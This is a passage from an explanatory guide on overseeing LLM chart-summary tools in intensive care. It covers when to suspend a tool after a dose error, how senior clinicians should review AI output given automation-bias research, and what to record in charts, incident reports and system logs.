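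Clinicians at the bedside usually don't know what caused an implausible output. The model may have selected an unlikely continuation by chance, a nurse may have mistyped the dose in a note, or the vendor may have changed the software that afternoon. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns that updates to AI tools may not be obvious and that clinicians may not hear about changes in what a tool does. Occasionally a doctor can find the cause in a minute, for example by searching the chart and finding the same wrong figure. The doctor can then correct the source and has much less reason to stop the summaries for everyone else.

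The next error may be hard to see, because AI models "fail silently", according to *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of an LLM that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the tool. Neither study took place in an ICU, where there is less time to correct a mistake.

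However, the tool could have made an invisible error the day before as well, and nobody stopped using it then. The first visible error matters only if it makes further errors more likely than staff had assumed. Some invented numbers show when it does. Suppose that:

- on a normal night, 1 summary in 500 contains a serious dose error;
- on a night when something in the software has broken, 1 in 10 does;
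- the software is broken on 1 night in 100.

A given summary is 50 times as likely to contain a wrong dose on a night when the software is broken as on a normal night, so finding one raises the probability that the software is broken from 1% to about 34%. If the doctor then checks the summaries for 11 other patients and finds no wrong doses, the probability falls to about 14%. If exactly one of the 11 has a wrong dose, it rises to about 90%. These figures hold if, on any one night, normal or broken, an error in one summary doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. With a worse tool, which gets a dose wrong in 1 summary in 20 even on a normal night, the first error would raise the probability only to 2%, though a hospital shouldn't be using such a tool for doses.

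The first serious error from a normally reliable tool is a good reason to stop the task. The most useful next step is to check the other drafts.

The claim that manual work is safe is the weakest part of the argument. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists manual copying and pasting as a source of errors, and tired doctors leave things out of summaries too. The argument still holds if manual work is no more dangerous than a tool in an unknown state. That is plausible for a unit that wrote its own summaries until last year, but less certain for staff who have never worked without the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the loss of skill from long use of AI remains poorly quantified.

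### Objections to an immediate stop

Some errors are random and will never recur, but a strict rule would stop the tool for each of them. If 1 summary in 100 contains a serious error, a 12-bed unit that produces one summary per bed each night has an 11% chance of a serious error on any given night, so it would stop using the tool about every nine nights. If minor errors counted as well, the tool might hardly run. The unit could instead discard any implausible output but stop the task only when the error could have affected care. If it still has to stop every nine nights, it should consider whether the tool is good enough to keep.

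An immediate stop also takes away a useful tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) reviews studies of AI scribes that give some idea of how much time staff would lose. In a 24-week randomised trial with 66 practitioners, the scribe saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day on notes. In another trial with 238 physicians, one product cut the time spent in notes by 9.5% and a second made no significant difference. Both trials tested scribes rather than chart summaries, and neither was specific to intensive care. If a summary tool saves a similar amount of time, a unit can manage without it for a night or two. A month would be harder, particularly if managers had already added work because they expected the tool to save time.

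Staff may also hide errors to keep the tool. If one report adds an hour of work a night for every colleague for a week, a doctor has a reason to correct the dose without reporting the error. Others may turn to a chatbot on their own phones, and NHS England already warns that some users get round local policies and approvals. This is probably the most serious objection to stopping the model, because the hospital would lose error reports as well as control over which tools staff use. Nobody seems to have measured how often staff do these things after a model is paused. They have less reason to hide anything if the first stop is short and limited to one task.

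### Asking the model again

A doctor who sees a wrong dose may regenerate the summary until the number looks right. This replaces the bad draft but doesn't show that the new one is safe.

Suppose 85 out of 100 drafts are correct, 10 contain an obvious error and 5 contain an error the doctor wouldn't notice. The doctor rejects any draft with an obvious error and generates another, so the draft the doctor keeps comes from the other 90. The chance that it contains a hidden error is 5 in 90, or 5.6%, slightly higher than the 5% among all drafts. But the doctor probably trusts it more after watching the model "correct" itself.

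Telling the model about the mistake makes the test even weaker. If the doctor types that the dose should be 0.15, the next draft will probably repeat that figure because it is now part of the text the model continues. This doesn't show the doctor whether the model can read the chart. Mohammad Azmi and colleagues plan to submit each patient's question to their chatbot in a new session so that earlier text cannot carry over. A new session would also keep the doctor's correction out of the next draft, but the doctor could still choose the draft that looks best. A better draft for one patient also doesn't fix whatever may be wrong with other patients' drafts.

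Repeated runs are useful in an investigation if the investigator fixes their number beforehand and counts every result. Even then, if the model gets the dose right 20 times out of 20, the true error rate for that record could be as high as 14% (the 95% confidence limit).

### Triggers set in advance

A unit can decide in advance which events will suspend the tool. The doctor on shift then doesn't have to argue about it at night, and people who like the tool have less room to make excuses for it. Haimovich and Fazel suggest three triggers: a serious error attributable to the system, an error rate above a set threshold, and a product update that nobody has validated. They pair these with a fallback workflow, but say that the evidence they reviewed includes no evaluation of whether such measures reduce harm from AI.

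A rule that suspends the model only when an error is "attributable" to it is hard to apply, because it can take weeks to establish whether the software, the chart or the user caused the error. Such a rule is useless to staff who have to decide overnight. It would be better to suspend the model on reasonable suspicion and decide after the investigation whether to resume its use.

Mohammad Azmi and colleagues put numbers on their triggers. Clinicians audit a random 10% of chatbot sessions each week and sort the errors into three grades:

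| Grade | Example | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A laxative interval that could upset the patient's salt balance | One error | Suspend the affected module at once, with urgent review |
| Major | Laxative timing wrong by more than six hours | 1% or more of audited sessions over two weeks | Find the root cause, correct the content and audit 25% of sessions until the rate falls |
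| Minor | Ambiguous wording | More than 5% of audited sessions in two reviews running | Refine the content and monitor more closely |

If the trial audits fewer than 100 sessions in the two weeks, a single major error will exceed the 1% threshold, and it plans to have only 48 patients in its chatbot group. Similarly, a 12-bed ICU would produce 168 overnight summaries in two weeks, and a 10% audit would cover about 17 of them, so one error would give a rate of 6%. A small unit may as well set its threshold at "one major error" and keep percentages for audits that pool several units.

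Sebin and Karaman Sebin match different problems to different responses. If the tool performs worse after an update, for example, the hospital might restrict it, suspend it or return to the old version. If staff rely on it unsafely, the hospital redesigns the workflow and retests. If it causes serious or recurring harm, the hospital may withdraw it. They offer no universal thresholds, arguing that acceptable error rates depend on the use, the staffing and the alternatives. Nobody has yet validated their scheme prospectively.

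### Restarting

The following conditions are based on reasoning, not trial evidence. Before a unit resumes using the tool, whether for one task or altogether, someone should have found the cause, the fix should have passed a test on the case that failed, and a named person should have signed off.

Finding the cause matters because an error that disappears without being fixed can return. The test should run the original record several times, because the output varies. It should also include other records with similar figures, since the vendor could otherwise patch one case and leave the fault in place. The clinical owner should sign for a task or a unit, and the oversight committee for a hospital. A vendor's assurance is not enough because, as Ngwu argues, the institution remains responsible for authorising the tool.

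Sometimes nobody will find the cause of an error, because the model is proprietary and even its developers can't always explain why it produced a particular sentence. A permanent ban after one unexplained error would be excessive for a tool that otherwise works well. The owner could instead remove the part that failed, or restart the tool, require a full check of every draft for a fixed period, and state in writing that the cause is unknown.

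Smaller stops require less before use resumes. If the doctor discarded a single draft, there is nothing to restart. If use was stopped for one patient, it should be enough for someone to correct the record and check a new draft against it line by line.

### The five scopes in the noradrenaline case

The junior doctor can immediately discard the draft with the dose of 1.5, without anyone's permission, and work from the pump and the chart, which both show 0.15.

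The doctor should also stop the task. A tenfold error in noradrenaline could have affected care, and the cause is unknown, so none of the night's summaries should go to the morning round. The doctor tells the nurse in charge, marks the drafts as unsafe to use and compares the infusion rates in the other patients' drafts with the rates on their pumps. The team uses the charts to prepare for the round.

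If the doctor searches this patient's record and finds "1.5" in a note typed at midnight, the model copied a human error and may repeat it in a handover note or discharge summary. Stopping every use of the model on this record until someone corrects the note would prevent that. If the other drafts contain no errors, the consultant could allow the summaries to resume the next night.

Pausing use of the model across the whole unit would be reasonable if another patient's draft also had a misplaced decimal point and the same fault appeared in a different task, such as nursing handovers. The consultant would order the pause, and the unit would switch to its downtime procedure.

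One near miss doesn't justify withdrawing the tool across the hospital, but the clinical owner should hear about it that morning because other wards may use the same software to summarise insulin or heparin doses. If the vendor installed an update the previous evening and a second ward reports the same fault, the oversight committee should suspend the tool everywhere or return to the earlier version. If no one finds the cause, the hospital could resume the summaries with infusion rates removed from the generated text and the charted values displayed directly.

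## Review by a senior clinician

In a senior review, a consultant or attending physician assesses the output and the patient before anyone acts. The junior doctor in the invented case has already stopped using the night's summaries because of the noradrenaline error (1.5 instead of 0.15), and must now decide whether to phone the consultant about this near miss and, if so, what to ask.

### What the senior is asked to judge

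The doctor could ask the consultant to judge the output, the patient or the decision. "Is this draft right?" is about the output, and checking a source usually answers it. "How sick is he?" is about the patient, and answering it requires an examination, or at least fresh readings. "Should we add a second drug?" is about the decision, which also depends on the likely benefit and on what the patient would want.

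The answers don't always agree. In the invented case, the draft is wrong, but the patient is stable and there is nothing to decide. If his blood pressure had been falling since 2 a.m., a doctor who rang and asked only whether 1.5 was a mistake would get the correct answer, but the consultant might hang up without learning that the patient was getting worse. A draft can also be accurate in every line and still lead to a poor plan.

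The call to the consultant should therefore begin with the patient's condition and end with a decision, whatever the consultant thinks of the draft. Devanand and colleagues ask for senior review of any output that informs management, which makes most sense as a review of the management itself. Urgent treatment shouldn't wait for this review. If the blood pressure collapses, the doctor treats the patient based on the monitor and the bedside findings, and someone can look at the draft later.

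### A sound order of work

The order below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a procedure for senior review in an ICU.

1. Assess the patient. By phone, the consultant has the junior doctor read out the blood pressure, the pump rate and the trend over the last few hours.
2. Read the original entries that bear on the question, such as the prescription or the laboratory result.
3. State what the plan would be if the model's draft didn't exist.
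4. Look at the output and list where it differs from the chart or the plan.
5. Settle each difference with a source the model didn't use, such as the pump, a repeat blood test or the family.
6. Decide, and tell the doctor and the nurse what to do.

Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, recommend a similar approach for high-risk decisions, in which the physician forms a view of the problem before consulting AI, rejects output that conflicts with physiology or bedside findings, and checks any treatment advice against a reliable source. They too present this as a proposal that needs testing. Some doctors already work this way. In the interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the system's recommendation to question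 that assessment.

Experiments on the order of review have had conflicting results. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study of nearly 800 participants in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's skin diagnosis if they saw it before forming their own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found an advantage for the opposite order. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it. Overall scores were 85% and 82% respectively, but the difference was not significant.

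The quality of the advice probably explains much of the conflict. Everett's trial had no planted errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. A consultant reviewing an output that a colleague already has reason to distrust is in a different position, and deference is then the main danger. Physicians who went first in that trial also took only a little longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631 for the others.

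### Why agreement with the model is weak confirmation

Réa-Neto and Vieira advise against treating a match between the model's answer and the consultant's plan as independent confirmation, because both are typically based on the same incomplete data and the same assumptions.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose that 15% of records contain an error that misleads both of them. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but most of their mistakes now coincide. When they agree, they are right only 83% of the time, which is hardly better than the doctor alone.

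If the 1.5 came from a mistyped note, a doctor who reads the note will get the same wrong dose as a model that copied it, so checking the pump is more useful than rereading the note.

A model's opinion sometimes comes from the doctor who is consulting it. Everett and colleagues designed their system to analyse each case independently, but when the clinician went first, the model received the clinician's answers along with the case. In a later analysis of 58 cases, they found that the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first and in 3% when the model had. A doctor who types "probably sepsis from a chest infection, do you agree?" therefore learns very little if the model agrees.

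The model's disagreements can be more useful than its agreement. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe a 74-year-old woman on her tenth day on a ventilator whose oxygen level stayed dangerously low. A blood test and a heart scan made the team suspect a clot in the lung. They asked an LLM what else could explain it, and it suggested air or tumour fragments in the lung's blood vessels. The team found no recent handling of a central line and no known cancer, so they judged both ideas unlikely and kept to their plan to give a blood thinner. The suggestions gave them two more causes to rule out. The model also agreed about the clot, but they couldn't count that as separate evidence.

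### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

Doctors generally expect to handle bad AI advice sensibly. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents agreed that a physician who disagrees with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult another senior physician. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested what ICU doctors actually do.

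Thirty-eight ICU physicians in London each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. The physician assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The physician could change the doses and ask for help again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

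The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so no AI was involved. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, in which the dose of one or both drugs was far too high or too low. The advice was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials.

Festor and colleagues found that physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They counted anyone with under five years of ICU experience as junior.

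| Response | All | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe recommendation | 83% | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior or second opinion | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Asked for a second opinion | – | 70% | 28% |

According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes physicians who let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would most likely have rejected it. The experiment recorded only the request, so no senior reviewed the recommendation. Counting these requests raises the figure from 83% to 92%, a difference of about seven trials that is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the remaining six or so trials, the physician neither rejected the advice nor asked for a senior opinion.

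The first row of the table contains a small inconsistency. The overall rate can't be 83% if the rate was 83% for seniors and 79% for juniors. The paper reports that 55% of the physicians (21 of 38) were senior, so the separate rates correspond to 62 stopped recommendations out of 76, while 83% overall corresponds to 63. The gap is probably a single trial, and it doesn't affect the conclusions.

Juniors and seniors did not differ significantly in either of the first two rows, but they differed clearly in how often they asked for help. Unsafe advice also prompted more requests. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation, 57% after an unsafe one and 36% after a safe one.

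The 29% is a useful warning that a rejected suggestion may not be wrong. Physicians chose widely different starting doses for the same patient, so some of them may have stopped a reasonable dose because it differed from their own. A consultant might reject a model's suggestion for the same reason.

After seeing unsafe advice, physicians also changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min, more than half the dose the patient in the invented case is receiving. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. A consultant who takes such a call should therefore ask what dose the doctor had planned before seeing the model's figure.

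### Where the physicians looked

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with about 700 when it was safe. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more than after safe advice, although the information needed to check the advice was not on the AI screen.

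*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment in more detail. Physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of 19 people. They rated the explanations as fairly useful, 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. Only six of the 19 had five or more years of ICU experience, so the results are weak evidence of how consultants read a screen.

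Nurses may do no better with explanations. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each monitored ten patients remotely and rated how worried they were about them. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by over 100%, even when the screen also showed annotated patient data that did not support the prediction. The software showed the percentage risk as a solid red bar, which the researchers said overwhelmed everything else. Very few participants were licensed, but the result is another reason for a reviewer to read the chart before opening the tool.

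### When a colleague argues for the bad advice

Festor and colleagues also tested whether another person could persuade physicians to accept unsafe advice. In one of each physician's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision. The decision stood in 95% of cases. Two physicians, both junior, first stopped the advice and then allowed it.

Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward. A consultant has more authority over a junior doctor than a nurse does, so pressure from a consultant might work more often, but the experiment didn't test that.

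The study probably overestimates how reliably physicians would stop unsafe advice in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the stopping rate. The physicians were under no time pressure, made a single decision for each patient, and had been told that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively. The advice was also just a pair of doses, and a tired doctor would find it harder to spot one misplaced decimal point in an LLM's fluent summary.

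### Whether seniors catch more errors

Calling a consultant is useful only if consultants catch errors that juniors miss. Experience seems to help, but consultants still miss many errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so even the very experienced group misread more than half of the time.

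Experts did better in the study that Columbia DBMI describes. Primary care physicians kept their diagnostic accuracy when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. The tasks differed, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had reason to check less carefully. A consultant who has used a reliable summary tool for months is in a similar position. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests LLMs for harmful medical advice, also notes that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept errors without noticing them.

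Senior clinicians don't always catch errors in ordinary practice either. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Experienced doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of gullet examinations, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones were especially reluctant to trust the AI. In an ICU, a consultant with that habit might delete an unfamiliar penicillin allergy from a draft without asking where it came from.

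How much seniority helps depends on the error. A bedside nurse can compare 1.5 on a draft with 0.15 on a pump as well as anyone. A consultant has much more to add in judging whether a treatment makes sense for a particular patient.

### Whether anyone senior is available at night

None of these experiments tested whether a doctor could reach a senior at 3 a.m. Festor and colleagues conclude that some tools may be suitable only for juniors who have access to senior advice, and suggest high-level supervision so that a second opinion is always available. When the consultant is on call from home, that advice comes by phone, perhaps with a remote view of the record.

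A unit could ask its doctors to call immediately if any of the following applies:

- the patient is unstable, or someone has already acted on the output;
- the doctor can't establish the truth from the pump, the chart or the patient;
- a treatment decision depends on the answer and can't wait until morning;
- the doctor thinks the whole unit should stop using the tool, which a junior can't order alone.

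None of these applies in the hypothetical case. The doctor knows the true dose, the patient is stable, and stopping the summaries required no permission. The doctor can wait and tell the consultant before the morning round.

A nervous junior may treat such a list as a reason not to call. That would be a loss, since the juniors in Festor's study let few unsafe recommendations through largely because they readily asked for help. The list should state the minimum, and a doctor who is unsure should call anyway.

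The unit also needs a named backup for when the consultant doesn't answer, such as a second consultant or a senior anaesthetist in the building. Until someone answers, the doctor should treat the patient based on bedside readings and not act on the model's suggestion. If a hospital can't arrange this cover, it could limit the tool at night to tasks that don't inform treatment.

### Whether the senior judges independently

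A consultant who reviews an output after forming a plan can still abandon the plan. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an LLM's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they kept their answer in only 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

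Whether physicians kept their own answer depended largely on the model's citations. When they thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the errors came from a working LLM and were not scripted. A source can seem to support an answer but not apply to the patient, for instance because a guideline covers a different kind of shock. The consultant should check that the source applies to this patient as well as that it contains the claim.

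Doctors can also keep believing an AI's claim as evidence against it accumulates. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians online for two experiments about an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

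In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, against 20% of untreated ones. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct answer was zero for both groups.

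The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the label and the outcomes, and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable, so following it may have been reasonable at first. That doesn't explain why so many still believed a useless drug worked after 60 patients, though people also overrate useless treatments without an AI when most patients recover anyway. The study used no LLM and no real patients, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, lists it as an incident. The OECD's partly AI-generated entry, *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, gives the type of harm as physical injury.

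Researchers have also begun randomised trials of deliberately wrong LLM advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians given erroneous recommendations with physicians given error-free ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests whether a behavioural nudge (a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices) reduces automation bias. In that trial, 72 physicians judged six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Both trials involve a doctor working with a model, whereas a trial of senior review would also need a second doctor to check the first one's decision.

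The phone call can undermine the independence of the consultant's review. If the junior opens with "the summary has him on 1.5, but I think that's wrong", the consultant hears the model's figure and the junior's verdict before any facts about the patient. Reading out the pump rate and blood pressure first avoids this. A consultant who persuaded the hospital to buy the tool, or who is its clinical owner, also has a stake in it and isn't the ideal person to decide whether it has failed.

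### When a pharmacist or an informatics lead is the better reviewer

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. This suggests choosing the reviewer who can most easily check the particular claim, even if that person isn't the consultant. The division of work below is based on this reasoning, and nobody has tested it.

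A pharmacist is the better reviewer if the doubt concerns a drug's dose, units, concentration, interactions or compatibility with another infusion. For example, it may be unclear whether a number in a draft is a dose in micrograms or a pump rate in millilitres per hour. Pharmacists make that distinction every day and can often tell which is meant from the prescription and the syringe label. The consultant still decides whether the patient needs the drug at all.

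An informatics lead, who looks after the clinical software, is the better reviewer if the doubt concerns the tool. The same error in several patients' drafts, a fault that began after an update, or one patient's results in another's summary all suggest a problem that examining a patient won't explain. The informatics lead can find out which entries the model received and whether the software changed overnight. They may have no clinical training, so their statement that the system is working normally should never count as approval of a treatment.

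In the invented case, once the patient is known to be safe, the pharmacist and the informatics lead would be more useful than the consultant. The pharmacist could check the drafts for errors in other drugs, and the informatics lead could trace where the 1.5 came from. Neither is likely to be in the building at 3 a.m., but both jobs can wait until morning because the doctor has already stopped the summaries.

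### If the senior accepts the doubtful output

If the consultant looks at the draft and says 1.5 is fine, the doctor should ask what the figure is based on, because the consultant may know something the doctor doesn't.

If the disagreement is about a fact, the doctor should state both values and their sources: "The pump is running at 0.15 and the draft lists 1.5. Which rate do you want?" This makes it hard for the senior clinician to approve the draft without considering the discrepancy, and checking the pump will show what the patient is receiving.

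A disagreement about treatment needs a different response. The consultant may agree with the model's suggestion of a second drug. If the consultant can justify the drug from the patient's condition, giving it becomes the consultant's own plan, and the doctor can question it like any other plan. "The model recommends it" is not a justification. Réa-Neto and Vieira propose that clinicians take high-stakes disagreements with an AI back to the team. They also want ICU teams to routinely ask "What are we missing?", because team members often notice something wrong but find no opening to say so.

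If the doctor or nurse still believes that the instruction would harm the patient, they should decline to carry it out, tell the consultant why, and call a second consultant through the hospital's usual route for clinical disagreements. The nurse in charge can also call the second consultant, and a pharmacist can withhold a drug while it is disputed. Meanwhile, the team continues the treatment that the bedside findings support, since leaving a stable patient at 0.15 for another ten minutes is far safer than trying a tenfold increase. Whoever writes the notes should record the disagreement.

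Even after the consultant accepts one draft, the tool's summaries stay off until the unit has met its conditions for using them again.

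## What to document

Devanand and colleagues tell clinicians to document an implausible output but don't say where or in how much detail. The junior doctor who found the noradrenaline error can write in the patient's chart and on the hospital's incident form, and the software may also have logged its activity. These records have different readers and purposes, so the doctor shouldn't paste the same account into the chart and the form.

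### Three records

| Record | Purpose | What belongs in it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's chart | Tells the next clinician what affected this patient's care | The correct facts, any treatment that followed from the error, its effect on the patient, and the withdrawal of the wrong draft | Theories about the software, blame, and any mention of an incident report |
| Incident report | Lets people who weren't there learn from the event | The exact output, how it differed from the chart or the patient, who noticed and what they did | Names where a role is enough, parts of the chart unrelated to the error, and guesses presented as facts |
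| System log | Preserves what the software did | The time, user, version and settings, the text the model received and the text it produced | Clinical opinion, and patient data the model didn't use |

This division follows from what each record is for, and no study has tested it.

The noradrenaline error didn't affect care, so the doctor who withdraws the draft only has to add a short note to the chart: "AI-drafted summary listed noradrenaline as 1.5 mcg/kg/min. Prescription and pump both 0.15. Summary withdrawn, treatment unchanged." If a nurse had turned the pump up to match the draft, the chart would also have to include what dose the patient received and for how long, what happened to his blood pressure, and what the team told his family. Doctors who treat him next week will read the chart but probably never see the incident report.

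The chart should also mention the model if its output influenced a decision. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for bowel surgeons in Great Britain and Ireland, recommends that clinical records include the role and extent of AI involvement in decisions and treatment. Devanand and colleagues want staff to document the model's advisory role in Tier 2 work. If the consultant had added a second drug after reading the model's suggestion, the note should include both the suggestion's influence and the consultant's own reasons for the drug.

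A detailed system log can't replace the doctor's report. The log might show that the software produced the draft at 2:10 a.m. and that the doctor opened it at 3:00, but those entries would be the same if the doctor had believed the draft's implausible value of 1.5 and phoned the family to say that the patient was dying. The log also doesn't record whether the patient was stable or what made the doctor suspicious. The log is still needed because the doctor can't see from the bedside which notes the software sent to the model.

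### Twelve fields for the incident report

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose twelve fields for reports of incidents involving AI. The table explains what each field is for and shows how it would be filled in for the invented case. The example entries assume that the doctor found no "1.5" anywhere in the patient's notes and that the infusion rates in the unit's other 11 drafts matched the pumps.

| Field | What an investigator can find out | Entry for the noradrenaline error |
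|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Whether the fault began with an update, and who else runs the same software | Overnight summary tool in the record system. No version on the screen; informatics lead to add it from the log |
| Intended use | Whether staff used the tool for a task the hospital hadn't approved | Summaries for the morning round. Staff used it as approved |
| Setting | Whether local conditions contributed | Adult ICU, 3 a.m., one junior doctor present, consultant on call from home |
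| Input | Whether the model received wrong facts or mishandled correct ones | Chart as it stood at 2:10 a.m., with 0.15 in the prescription and the pump record. Informatics lead to retrieve the text the model received |
| Output and stated uncertainty | What was wrong, and whether anything warned the reader | "Noradrenaline 1.5 mcg/kg/min", with no warning. Full draft attached |
| User response | How someone caught the error, or why nobody did | Doctor compared the draft with the pump and rejected it |
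| Later action | Whether the error reached treatment, tests or other documents | None. Pump rate unchanged, and nobody copied the draft |
| Severity | How urgently the hospital needs to act | Near miss, no harm. Severe harm possible if someone had set the pump to 120 micrograms a minute instead of 12 |
| Affected subgroup | Whether some kinds of patient face more errors | Man with sepsis, 80 kg, on a drug dosed by weight. No known pattern |
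| Corrective action | What the hospital has tried, and whether it worked | Draft withdrawn and overnight summaries stopped across the unit. Cause not yet known |
| Recurrence | Whether the fault is repeating | No earlier case known to the doctor. No wrong infusion rates in the other 11 drafts |
| Denominator, if definable | How much use produced the error | 12 summaries that night |

Doctors can easily neglect the input field because they usually see only the output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports of harm involving AI devices rarely separate the AI from hardware, data transfer, workflow and the user. "Wrong dose in AI summary" could describe several faults. The model may have received 0.15 and written 1.5. A colleague may have typed 1.5 into a note, which the model copied, or the software that fetches infusion rates may have misplaced the decimal point before the model received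 any text. The chart would show 0.15 in both the first and last cases, so an investigator needs the text the model received to tell them apart.

An incident report needs two severity grades, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could have occurred. If the form records only actual harm, a tenfold noradrenaline error that someone caught gets the same grade as a misspelt name.

A hospital can find a disparity between patient groups only if many reports record the relevant characteristic under "affected subgroup". Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of pulse oximeters (sensors that estimate blood oxygen through the skin), which missed low oxygen more often in Black patients. Those devices aren't AI, but a model that summarises their readings would repeat the error. On a unit with 12 beds, however, a patient's age, ethnicity and diagnosis may identify them, so the form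 should ask only for characteristics that could plausibly matter to the error.

The schema has no separate fields for the time of the output or the type of error, and a hospital should add both. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians sort errors in AI-written discharge documents into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, contradictions and language problems. The noradrenaline dose would be a factual error. With an omission, there is no wrong sentence to quote, so the report should quote the chart entry that the model left out.

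Fixed fields also make reports easier to compare. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites an analysis of about 2,900 US incident reports that found major inconsistencies, and adds that narrative notes vary particularly widely between institutions. But a tired doctor may abandon a form with twelve compulsory boxes. The doctor could fill in just the output, the setting, the response and the immediate harm, and attach the draft. The informatics lead could add the version and the input later, and the safety team could add recurrence and the denominator.

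Sebin and Karaman Sebin intend these fields to help investigators estimate how often incidents occur, compare systems and find causes. They warn against assuming that the AI caused every reported event. The fields, like the rest of their scheme, are untested.

### Comparison with a drug-reaction report

Hospitals have long used a similar form for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) compares reports about AI with reports of suspected drug reactions. The table matches the contents of a drug report with their nearest equivalents for an LLM.

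| Suspected drug reaction | LLM error |
|---|---|
| Name and batch number of the drug | Product and version |
| Reason for giving it | Intended use |
| Dose and dates | Input and time of the output |
| Other drugs the patient was taking | Other software that supplied or changed the text |
| Description of the reaction | Output, later action and severity |
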